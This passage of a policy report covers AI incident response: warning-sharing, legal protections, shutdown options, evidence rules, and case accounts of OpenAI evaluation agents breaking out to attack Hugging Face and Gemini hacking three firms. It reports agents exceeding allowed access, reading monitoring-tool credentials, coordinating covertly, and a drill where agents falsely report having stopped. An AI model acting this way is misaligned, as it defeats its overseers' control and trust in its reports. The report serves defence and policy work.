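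Some callers will lie about who they are. A man who claims to represent the shipping firm might want to get a competitor's account banned or find out who its customers are. The developer can safely preserve the relevant logs as soon as he calls. It can then check his identity by calling the firm's published number before suspending any account or disclosing any information.

Researchers who report flaws also need legal protection. To test whether a model will believe a made-up story about a security test, a researcher has to tell it one, which looks like an attack in the logs. The agencies recommend that companies promise to treat good-faith research as authorised under anti-hacking laws, and advise against blanket non-disclosure agreements. An AI developer should also promise not to ban researchers' accounts for permitted tests. But it can authorise tests only on its own systems, so a researcher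 who had an agent attack someone else's payroll server would still be breaking the law.

### One flaw in several developers' models

A trick that works on one model often works on others. Suppose a researcher finds that the security-test story works on models from five developers. She has to find a contact at each company and persuade all five to keep quiet until each has a fix. If one announces its fix early, attackers can try the trick on the other four companies' models.

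For ordinary software, CISA uses a platform called VINCE, run by Carnegie Mellon University, where a coordinator can work with a researcher and several software makers on the same case. Gold Eagle also sends out its findings through VINCE. The same arrangement could work for AI models if developers agreed on a common report format and a date for publication.

Some AI failures don't fit a warning system built around software patches. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that when a model uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no patch to issue and no vulnerability number to publish. Other companies can still learn what the agent did and test whether their own agents do the same.

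Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for such cases in August 2026. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations. Under the draft, they would confidentially report security incidents and near misses, promptly notify affected organisations and analyse the failures together. SAFE could then publish tests and detection rules that anyone can reuse, for both open-weight and proprietary models. No single company would control its findings.

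Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable because companies rarely publicise an agent's failed attempt to break out. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect such reports, but found no widely adopted system for AI. SAFE could help provide one, but it was still a draft when the alliance announced it, and it would depend on companies being willing to describe their own failures.

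### Legal protection that keeps expiring

Company lawyers often have to approve a warning before it goes out. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes approval easier for warnings about cyber threats. It protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over sharing signs of an attack, or ways to stop one, with each other or the government. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law. Companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the law also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

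The law that provides this protection lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Four days before the law's original expiry date, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that CISA had no final plan for continuing its automated exchange of warnings without the law.

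Congress has since extended the law to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The law will lapse for a third time unless Congress extends it again by 11 December.

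Companies could still share warnings after a lapse, but their lawyers would have to assess the risk each time. That could cause a week's delay like the one that gave the man in the example above six extra days. Industry groups also say that Gold Eagle depends on the law's protections.

In July 2026 DHS set up ANCHOR-CI, a group of councils where officials and critical infrastructure companies discuss threats. Its charter omits the liability protections that encouraged participants in its predecessor to discuss incidents openly, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

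Some AI warnings may fall outside the 2015 law even when it is in force. The proxy address and leaked password in the payroll case look like ordinary signs of a cyberattack. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent is harder to classify, because the danger isn't to a computer.

### Competition, privacy and trade secrets

Competitors that jointly agree to refuse a customer can break antitrust law. Exchanging facts and letting each company decide for itself is safer, and it also reduces the risk that companies copy each other's mistakes. The Forum says that its legal arrangements keep members within antitrust law, but Meserole asked for clearer official guidance on what they can share. He also asked for clearer guidance on export-control law, which can restrict sharing technical information with foreigners, and on cases where information that a company volunteers to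 an agency might become public.

Privacy law makes it harder to share information about a person than about a method of misuse. In the EU, a company needs a legal basis for sharing a customer's name or network address. Preventing fraud or protecting a network can qualify, but the company should send only what the recipient needs. Developers could use the cryptographic methods that Egan and Heim suggested for compute providers to compare their lists of banned users. This comparison would miss a user who gives each company a different name.

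Warnings can also expose trade secrets. If a developer explains exactly how it caught the man, a competitor can copy its filter, and a criminal who obtains the explanation can learn to evade it. The developer can instead send examples of the trick without saying which signal it used to detect him. The Forum's limits on use also help, although a member may struggle to prove that a competitor broke them.

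Companies may also keep quiet because they fear that a warning will trigger a duty to report. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting deadline will run from when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a message telling competitors "our agent may have injured someone" could later be evidence that the 72 hours had begun. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting requirements, and it does not take part in mandatory reporting itself.

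Legislators could specify that sharing a warning doesn't count as an admission and doesn't by itself start the deadline for reporting an incident. They should still require a report when the facts meet the definition of an incident, or companies could avoid reporting incidents by calling them shared warnings. The White House task force discussed standards for both reporting and sharing on 12 November 2026, so it has a chance to keep the two separate.

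### Has sharing made anyone faster?

Nobody appears to have published evidence that sharing warnings between AI companies has sped up a response to misuse. The Forum says its first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it doesn't give response times or say how many accounts or attacks members found using shared information. Anthropic told industry partners about GTG-1002, but it didn't say whether any of them found the group on their own systems.

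In the best available example, an outside tip led Anthropic to end the contractors' unauthorised access within 90 minutes, after it had lasted for weeks. This suggests that an outside report can end a long detection delay, but it is one case and doesn't show that warnings between competitors work as well.

The Forum could publish better evidence without naming anyone. For each warning, members could record when the sender first noticed the problem, when it sent the warning and when each recipient acted on it. They could also count the accounts that each recipient found only because of the warning. If a recipient found five suspicious accounts but its own filters had already flagged four, only one would count.

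## Stopping misuse once it is found

Suppose the coding assistant's staff trace the payroll break-in to user 5512 while his agents are still running. They can ban him, but that won't remove the administrator account "print2" from the shipping firm's server. They could switch off network access for every customer's agents, which would stop any copycats but also interrupt a lot of legitimate work. They need an action that stops the attack quickly and disrupts as few other people as possible.

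### Seven ways to cut off access

The table lists the main options, roughly from the least collateral harm to the most. It assumes the coding assistant has 20,000 customers and the developer has 5 million accounts. The times are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

| Action | Who can take it | Time to carry out | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a request | Deployer or developer | Under a second | Nobody, if the filter is right |
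| Suspend an account | Deployer, or developer if it can tell users apart | Minutes | Colleagues who share the account |
| Revoke a key or password | Whoever issued it | Minutes, or days if other systems rely on it | All 20,000 customers, if the developer revokes the coding assistant's key |
| Restrict a capability, such as network access | Deployer or developer | Minutes to hours | Every customer who uses it |
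| Limit a model to vetted users | Developer | Hours, or weeks if nobody has vetted them yet | Everyone not on the list |
| Withdraw a model | Developer | Minutes to hours | Up to 5 million accounts |
| Stop a customer's machines | Compute provider | Minutes | Everyone who relies on those machines |

Broad actions can be quick to carry out. A developer can withdraw a model within an hour, but its managers may argue for days about whether to do so. The harm in the last row also depends on the customer. If the man rents two chips to run an open-weight model, the provider can stop his machines without harming anyone else.

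Stopping a single agent may achieve little. In the payroll case, agent A started agents B and C, so if the staff stop only B, agent A can start a replacement. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a similar concern from NIST's May workshop. Isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach several tools and services, so participants wanted containment to follow the agent's permissions. For the payroll staff, this would mean cancelling every permission that traces back to user 5512's request, wherever his agents were running. The shipping firm would still have to secure its own server.

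### Deployment corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a framework for developers that discover a serious danger after releasing a model, whether from misuse or from the model's own behaviour. It sorts the possible responses into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities or features, banning certain uses, and shutting it down.

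Rate limits work best against large campaigns. At four requests per second, an attacker makes 14,400 requests in an hour. With a limit of 100 per hour, the same work would take six days. But the payroll break-in might need fewer than 100 requests, so the limit wouldn't slow it down.

The framework has four stages. In preparation, the developer identifies threats, sets the triggers for each response, decides who has authority to act, and arranges fallbacks for customers. In monitoring and analysis, it gathers data on how people use the model and passes worrying cases to those decision-makers. In execution, it decides how to respond, applies the restriction, and notifies customers and authorities. In recovery and follow-up, it repairs the model, restores service, and works out what to change.

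O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that raises its hourly limit on prompts, which suddenly makes agents practical. Journalists then discover that people are using the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team follows an existing plan for such cases and restores the old limit, except for approved customers such as emergency services. It warns customers and notifies CISA and the Frontier Model Forum. Several months later, after investigators have identified the culprits and the company has added other safeguards, it lifts the restriction.

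Developers have since adopted much of the toolkit. They routinely ban accounts, and some require identity checks before giving access to their most capable models. Industry guidance has also grown to include the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), which follows NIST's general guide to incident response and separates the responsibilities of AI providers from those of their customers.

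Government guidance has moved more slowly. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for adding AI to existing incident-response practices, as Raunak and Cihon explained at the NIST workshop. NIST now plans to update its general guide and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

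In August 2026, nearly three years after the framework appeared, OpenAI was still developing triggers for misbehaviour by its own models and clarifying who could decide to stop those models. The framework relies on the developer controlling access to the model, so it offers little help once someone has published the weights.

### Ten practices for control incidents

The guide that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 contains ten voluntary practices. They address control incidents during training and evaluation, mainly at organisations whose agents work on long tasks with little supervision. The payroll break-in is misuse rather than a control incident, but many of the practices would help there too.

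| Stage | Practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Open a channel for reports from outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the agents' reasoning as well as the network |
| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from the monitors and their logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve the model and its environment |
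| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the agents involved and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Safe restart | Test the containment before resuming |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Share timelines and transcripts with them |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then share more voluntarily |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

The agencies want companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a system's configuration. Companies should therefore use infrastructure once and discard it where possible, so that an agent can't leave anything behind for the next one. They can also plant "canaries", such as a fake password that no legitimate task requires. If an agent uses the password, this alerts the monitors that the agent has left its permitted area.

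#### Evidence

Investigators need records beyond the conversation itself. According to a legal summary in National Law Review, the agencies recommend preserving the model's parameters, saved versions from earlier in training, the test environment and the network logs, as far as the investigation requires. Companies should also keep records of the actions their controls rejected, which can show what an agent was trying to do before it found something that worked.

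People should verify the key facts, and companies should cross-check them with models from a different family. A false story that misled one model may not mislead another, though both could make the same mistake.

Preserving all this can conflict with a company's promises to delete data. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile these practices with their retention and privacy rules beforehand. In the payroll case, the company that provides the coding assistant could state in its contracts that a confirmed attack suspends automatic deletion for the accounts involved.

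#### Shutdown

Companies should automatically stop the runs involved in an incident and pause similar agents. They should then cancel any credentials the agents obtained, rebuild the environments they compromised and remove hidden ways back in. Pausing similar agents delays some research, but agents that share a model and an environment may fail in the same way.

The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also want shutdown policies for cases of tampering with monitors. Such policies matter because a company can't safely wait for an alarm from a system that an agent may be able to switch off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

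#### Safe restart

Before agents resume work, the company should rebuild their systems from verified versions and fix the weaknesses the agents exploited. It should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. It should also replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, though passing this test is only weak evidence of safety because an agent may find a different route next time. Senior leaders should approve the restart only if they are satisfied with the remaining risk, and the company should record their decision.

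If the company responds to an incident during training by penalising only the misconduct its monitor catches, the model may learn to hide misconduct from the monitor. The agencies therefore recommend recovering in a way that neither reinforces the original behaviour nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect.

#### Notice to victims

Companies should notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised or exploited, including those used only to reach the final target. They should share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. A transcript would help the shipping firm, for example, by revealing the "print2" account and the stolen password.

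Parnes objects that the guide leaves victims exposed because it tells AI companies what to do but gives no comparable instructions to a firm that finds somebody else's agent on its server. The guide's recommended channel for outside reports helps only victims who know which company to contact, and Hugging Face didn't know whose agent had attacked it.

Victims need a guide of their own, even if the agencies wrote theirs for companies that train agents. A useful starting point is a readiness checklist from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, based on the Hugging Face incident. A company can use it to check whether its response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers.

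### The Hugging Face attack

In a July 2026 control incident, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories while looking for answers to the test.

The timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report, which it published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
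|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alarm about agents in a hacking evaluation. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have gained administrator control of an internal server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops the intrusion |
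| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alarm sounds at OpenAI at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
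| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports |

Hugging Face stopped the attack itself two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Defenders may need an open-weight model because analysing stolen passwords and attack code can set off a commercial model's misuse filters. The SANS checklist covers whether a company could switch if its usual provider refused to analyse the evidence. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted security users.

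OpenAI's alarm on 19 July came just over eight days after the intrusion began and six days after it ended. Staff then took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the evaluation. In the meantime, the agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day, so notification was fast once somebody had made the connection.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two incidents almost by accident. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and told the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation, which also found the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI realised during this exchange that the two incidents were the same. If Hugging Face already had the server's name on 16 July, sending it privately to the large developers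 might have saved four days.

Triage was the slowest step, since OpenAI had seen warning signs well before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining internet access that its task didn't allow. The June alarm came two weeks before the attack, and staff discovered the server takeover six days before it. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents were coordinating. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

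Stopping the June run would not have been enough, because other runs carried out the attack. But if OpenAI had kept all its hacking evaluations paused until it understood what the agents were doing, the July runs would not have started. Instead, it fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the evaluations two days after discovering the takeover, and the agents were back on the internet within a day.

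Containment also took longer than stopping the evaluation. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every job using the main model's family. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference with the main model, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. A company therefore needs a current list of a model's copies to be sure it has stopped them all. OpenAI says its products remained available throughout.

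The independent investigation can't show whether the June decision was reasonable. For Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Virtually all their data came from 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI requested, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which missed them.

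Hugging Face's early notice also shows the value of reporting before an investigation is complete. The company first reported access to limited internal datasets and passwords, then published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how the company later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and which third parties were involved. If Hugging Face had waited until every detail was right, OpenAI might have taken even longer to make the connection.

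### Who may order a shutdown

A developer can usually stop its own model whenever it wants. Governments become important when a developer can't see the danger or won't act on it.

The European Commission, whose AI Office is investigating the Hugging Face incident, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk and, where necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that ignores the request. Before acting, the Commission normally gives the developer at least ten working days to respond, but it can skip this step in urgent cases. These powers suit a model that remains dangerous for weeks, but they would not stop a break-in that takes ten minutes.

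The US government intervened more abruptly in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for 18 days. It was concerned about potential misuse through a jailbreak that Anthropic described as narrow.

A new filter or a restriction to vetted users might have been enough if the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic said, but a complete withdrawal may have been justified if officials had secret evidence of a greater danger. Either way, Hersman's complaint that the two sides lacked shared facts and an established process is persuasive. Such a process could specify what evidence the government must show the developer and what the developer must fix to end the withdrawal.

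Recommendations that Governor Newsom presented in November would give California officials an emergency power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI system if its developer refused to contain it, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They would also require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. Becerra, the governor-elect, wants to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

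A shutdown power would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI didn't refuse to contain its agents in June and no state official knew they needed containing. The power is most useful when officials learn of a danger that the developer disputes, so they need good incident reports first. The legislature could limit how long a wrongful order lasts by having every order expire after 72 hours unless a judge extends it.

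### Wrongful shutdowns and dangerous delays

A response is worth taking if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the harm it causes. Suppose the payroll attack would cost the shipping firm $500,000 and a response would prevent the whole loss. The lowest probability of a real attack that justifies the response is then the cost of the response divided by $500,000. The last column is for a case in which criminals are about to use the same trick against 1,000 firms, with $500 million at stake.

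| Response | Cost to honest users | Probability needed, one firm | Probability needed, 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent for an hour | $500 | 0.1% | Stops only one attack |
| Suspend one business for a day | $20,000 | 4% | Stops only one attack |
| Switch off network access for 20,000 customers for a day | $1 million | Never worthwhile | 0.2% |
| Withdraw the model from 5 million accounts for a day | $100 million | Never worthwhile | 20% |

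The figures are invented, but they show why a company should pause an agent on fairly weak evidence and then investigate. They also show how quickly the cost of a long withdrawal grows, since 18 days at $100 million a day would come to $1.8 billion.

Cutting off access to a model may do little harm on average but serious harm to people who depend on it for something urgent. A day without a coding assistant would only inconvenience most customers, but if a hospital uses the same model to sort emergency calls, patients could die. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest exempting approved critical customers from some restrictions and helping others arrange a fallback. Exemptions also give criminals a reason to steal a hospital's key, since it would keep working after other customers lost access, so exempt customers need closer monitoring during an incident.

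Developers have an incentive to delay withdrawing a model, because they lose revenue when they withdraw it, while victims suffer most of the harm from delay. O'Brien and colleagues also point to legal and reputational risks, and to the risk that a cautious company will lose customers to a less cautious one. Officials have different incentives. They may face severe criticism if they fail to stop an attack, but they don't bear the losses from a wrongful shutdown.

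### Triggers and drills

A company can make many of these decisions before an emergency. Saul recommends setting out the options in a decision tree that includes the consequences of doing nothing. Without this preparation, human responders may be too slow. Participants at the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures could unfold faster than people can react.

OpenAI plans to link each severity level to a response. Its triggers will include attempts to get around limits, unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to bypass another company's security. It also intends to specify who can pause an activity, isolate systems, approve notices to affected parties and authorise a restart.

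On 27 June the evaluation continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. With a good trigger, it would have stopped automatically and resumed only after a named senior person had reviewed the evidence and approved the restart in writing. Companies can use very sensitive triggers for internal tests, where a false alarm delays some research. For a product with 5 million accounts, they should begin with narrow actions such as pausing one agent.

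Companies also have to check that the switch works. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders agents to stop and then checks that they have no access and are doing nothing. The organisation should test agents in teams, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do, and about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack.

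Suppose that in a drill, the coding assistant's company orders ten agents to stop. All ten report that they have, but the network log shows that a sub-agent is still working with its own key. The company would have missed this fault if it had relied on the agents' reports. The staff can then change the shutdown so that it cancels every key in the chain, and repeat the drill.

Tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary emergency, test whether they know whom to call and who can make decisions. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes exercises with AI companies and other industries. The second exercise tested a draft of the agency's playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. The SANS checklist suggests a harder version, with two or more serious incidents in the same week. Holding some drills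 at weekends would also be realistic, because the Hugging Face attack began on a Saturday and the alarm that finally led OpenAI to stop its agents sounded on a Sunday.

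## Obstacles created by private ownership

Private companies own the models, the logs and nearly all the data centres, so a public authority investigating an incident needs their cooperation or a court order. OpenAI is also writing its own shutdown triggers and will be the first to judge whether they work.

### Choosing what to look for and what to disclose

In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test of its hacking skills. This was a control incident, because nobody had told it to attack real companies. The Israeli start-up Irregular, which tests models for several developers, ran the exercise. It told Gemini to get information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It had also left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports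 that Gemini cracked a password in one run. In two others, it searched for the company's name, found other companies' login details in public code repositories, and used them.

Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, after OpenAI had revealed that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face attack. Google publicly confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). By then, 110 to 140 days had passed since the break-ins, and Google had known about them for seven or eight weeks.

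According to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google told the three companies and federal authorities. It saw no need to tell the public, because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the systems as real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak, because a company that runs a bug bounty invites the testers, whereas Gemini reached these three companies by accident.

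Google was right to warn the victims before the public, because they needed the warning more. But an earlier public announcement would have helped outsiders see a pattern, since Irregular says the same security problems led to incidents with other developers' models. Outsiders also can't check that the break-ins were harmless, because Google hasn't named the companies or the version of Gemini.

An AI company decides what misuse to search for on its own systems. A developer that earns a lot from security testers, for example, may prefer not to check whether the testers' clients really ordered the tests. In late September, Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. The companies will largely decide which of these incidents, if any, are trivial.

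One remedy is for outsiders to look for incidents independently. The research lab Transluce found that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack the US Department of Education's website. OpenAI then confirmed this and said its agents had also meddled with the sites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Another is to protect more whistleblowers. California's expert panel wants to extend the state's protections to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

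Outside investigation and whistleblowing both miss a lot of misuse. Transluce could find AI agents that had touched public websites, but a private conversation with a model about making a nerve agent leaves no public trace. A whistleblower can report only what somebody in the company has noticed.

### The cost of being honest

A company that discloses an incident may lose customers, and its share price may fall. It also gives evidence to people who want to sue it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, federal regulators, congressional committees and foreign governments are investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively.

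Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost contracts and legal fees. If the developer hides it and somebody exposes it later, the cost is $60 million, because customers also stop trusting the company. Hiding the incident is cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 20 ÷ 60, or about 33%. A fine for failing to report lowers that threshold.

| Maximum fine for not reporting | Cost if exposed | Hiding is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below |
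|---|---|---|
| None, because no law requires a report | $60 million | 33% |
| $1 million, as in California | $61 million | 33% |
| $300 million, or 3% of revenue, as in the EU | $360 million | 6% |

California's fine barely changes the calculation. The first row applies to most misuse anyway, including the payroll break-in, because the reporting laws don't cover these events.

Legislators can also make disclosure less risky, for example by limiting liability for companies that report. California took a cautious step in this direction with SB 813, a law on AI auditors. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes the bill's earlier drafts. One would have let a developer defend itself against injury claims by showing that an approved body had certified its model. A later draft weakened this to a presumption, which the victim could rebut, that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final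 law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

The final version is better for victims, since a certificate could have protected a developer whose model was dangerous in ways the audit had missed. But it gives companies little reason to be candid, because it rewards a developer for having an audit whether or not the developer discloses later incidents.

### Contracts that divide the evidence

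Suppose the coding assistant's company buys access to the model through a reseller and runs its agents on a cloud company's machines. The shipping firm knows only the network address that the intruder came from. The cloud company can match that address to the coding assistant's company, which can use the time of the connection to identify user 5512. The developer has the filter's score for his request, but its contract is with the reseller, whose key may cover dozens of businesses. None of these four companies has a duty to combine its evidence with the others'.

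The victim, the shipping firm, has no contract with any of them. Even if every agreement in the chain guaranteed audits and prompt notice of incidents, only the customers who signed would have those rights.

Executive Gov reports that participants at NIST's May workshop wanted contracts to include incident-notification clauses and clear channels of communication, as well as audit rights. Large buyers such as governments could insist on these terms, but a small company usually has to accept the developer's standard contract.

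Contracts can also leave basic matters unclear. Irregular told *The Wall Street Journal* that Gemini wasn't supposed to have internet access. But these evaluations typically do use the internet, and a source told Axios that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests should run (Sabin).

It would help if each contract named one company to assemble the evidence after an incident. In cases of misuse, the deployer is the natural choice because it knows the user and deals with both the cloud company and the model's seller. However, a deployer may be a start-up with three employees, or its managers may be the ones misusing the model.

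A public body could investigate major incidents. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, which would create a five-member federal board for this purpose, with no regulatory powers. The board would need the power to demand records from every company in the chain, and it would be far too small to investigate ordinary break-ins like the payroll case.

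### How governments can obtain private records

The main US law on access to stored messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It covers companies that carry or store other people's communications, and it requires stronger legal grounds for more sensitive records. In the EU, police rely on national law for companies in their own country. Since 18 August 2026, they have also been able to use the e-Evidence Regulation, which lets an authority in one member state send an order directly to a company in another.

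| What the police want | United States | EU cross-border order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details and login times of user 5512 | Subpoena | Prosecutor or judge |
| Other records, such as whom an account contacted | Court order based on specific facts | Judge, for serious or listed offences such as hacking |
| Prompts and answers | Search warrant, in practice | Judge, for serious or listed offences such as hacking |

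The US statute still allows investigators to get some older messages without a warrant. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution protects the contents of emails, and large providers have generally insisted on a warrant since then. How the statute applies to AI is less certain, because Congress had email and rented storage in mind, whereas a prompt goes to the company's own model rather than another person.

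Under the EU regulation, a company normally has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety, or critical infrastructure. The European Commission can also demand documents from a developer under the AI Act, but that power is for supervising the model rather than finding out what a particular user typed.

Police can also order a company to preserve records while they prepare their case. In the United States, they can do so for 90 days without going to a judge, and can renew the order once. But they have to know which company to ask. If the cloud company, the coding assistant's company and the reseller each take two weeks to identify the next company in the chain, the police reach the developer on day 42. A developer that deletes prompts after 30 days would have deleted the man's prompt 12 days earlier.

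#### Volunteering information and searching on request

The Stored Communications Act also limits what companies may volunteer. A company may give the authorities the contents of messages if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury and that the disclosure can't wait. This exception would cover a user who describes a bomb he is about to plant, but not the payroll break-in. The Act puts fewer restrictions on giving account records to private parties than to the government, so the developer can name the man to the shipping firm more freely than to the police. While the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats remains in force, companies can also pass on signs of an attack.

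The Constitution's Fourth Amendment also limits monitoring. It prohibits unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't restrict private companies. If the developer searches its logs for its own reasons and finds the man, it can pass on what the Act allows, and prosecutors can generally use that information. If the FBI asks the developer to search every account for stories about security tests, a court may treat the developer as the government's agent. The FBI would then have needed a warrant, and without one a judge could exclude the evidence. But the FBI would be very unlikely to get a warrant for 5 million accounts when it suspects one person.

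The same problem could affect the fusion centre that Hersman proposes. If intelligence officials gave a developer a list of suspicious questions and asked it to search for the people who had typed them, defence lawyers would argue that the government had conducted the search. That argument would be weaker if officials only described the threat and the developer decided for itself how to protect its service.

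As a compromise, legislators could require AI developers to report severe misuse that they find, without requiring them to look for it. US law already applies this rule to online companies that find child sexual abuse material. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, but requires hosts to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. Under such a rule, an AI developer could still avoid reporting by choosing not to look.

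### Data centres and customers in different countries

Suppose the shipping firm is in Greece, the coding assistant's company in Germany, the developer in California and the cloud company's machines in Malaysia. A Greek judge can order the German company to produce its records within ten days. The judge can also send an order to the Californian developer, because a separate EU directive requires companies offering covered services in the EU to name an office or representative there to receive orders. But the Stored Communications Act generally prohibits US companies from giving the contents of messages to foreign governments, so the developer might be unable to obey both laws.

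The US CLOUD Act of 2018 deals with part of this problem. It requires US companies to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. It also allows the US government to make agreements that let foreign police send orders directly to US companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements. Other countries usually have to send a formal request through the US Justice Department. In 2013, a White House review group estimated that these requests took about ten months on average.

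The machines in Malaysia raise another difficulty, because the November 2026 export rule gives data centres abroad a reason to keep customer records but doesn't entitle the Greek police to see them.

Police can preserve evidence abroad faster than they can obtain it. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which more than 70 countries have joined, requires each member to have a contact point available at all hours to help preserve data. But neither China nor Russia has joined. These arrangements also depend on the police knowing that a crime has taken place and whom to ask. They would not have sped up OpenAI's email to Australia about the control incident involving the Medicare portal, because the Australian government didn't know about the incident.

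Faster access also carries the risk that a government will identify a dissident by presenting its request as an ordinary criminal case. The CLOUD Act therefore limits its agreements to countries that adequately protect privacy and civil liberties, so the agreements won't cover some of the countries where data centres are growing fastest.

### Open-weight models on private machines

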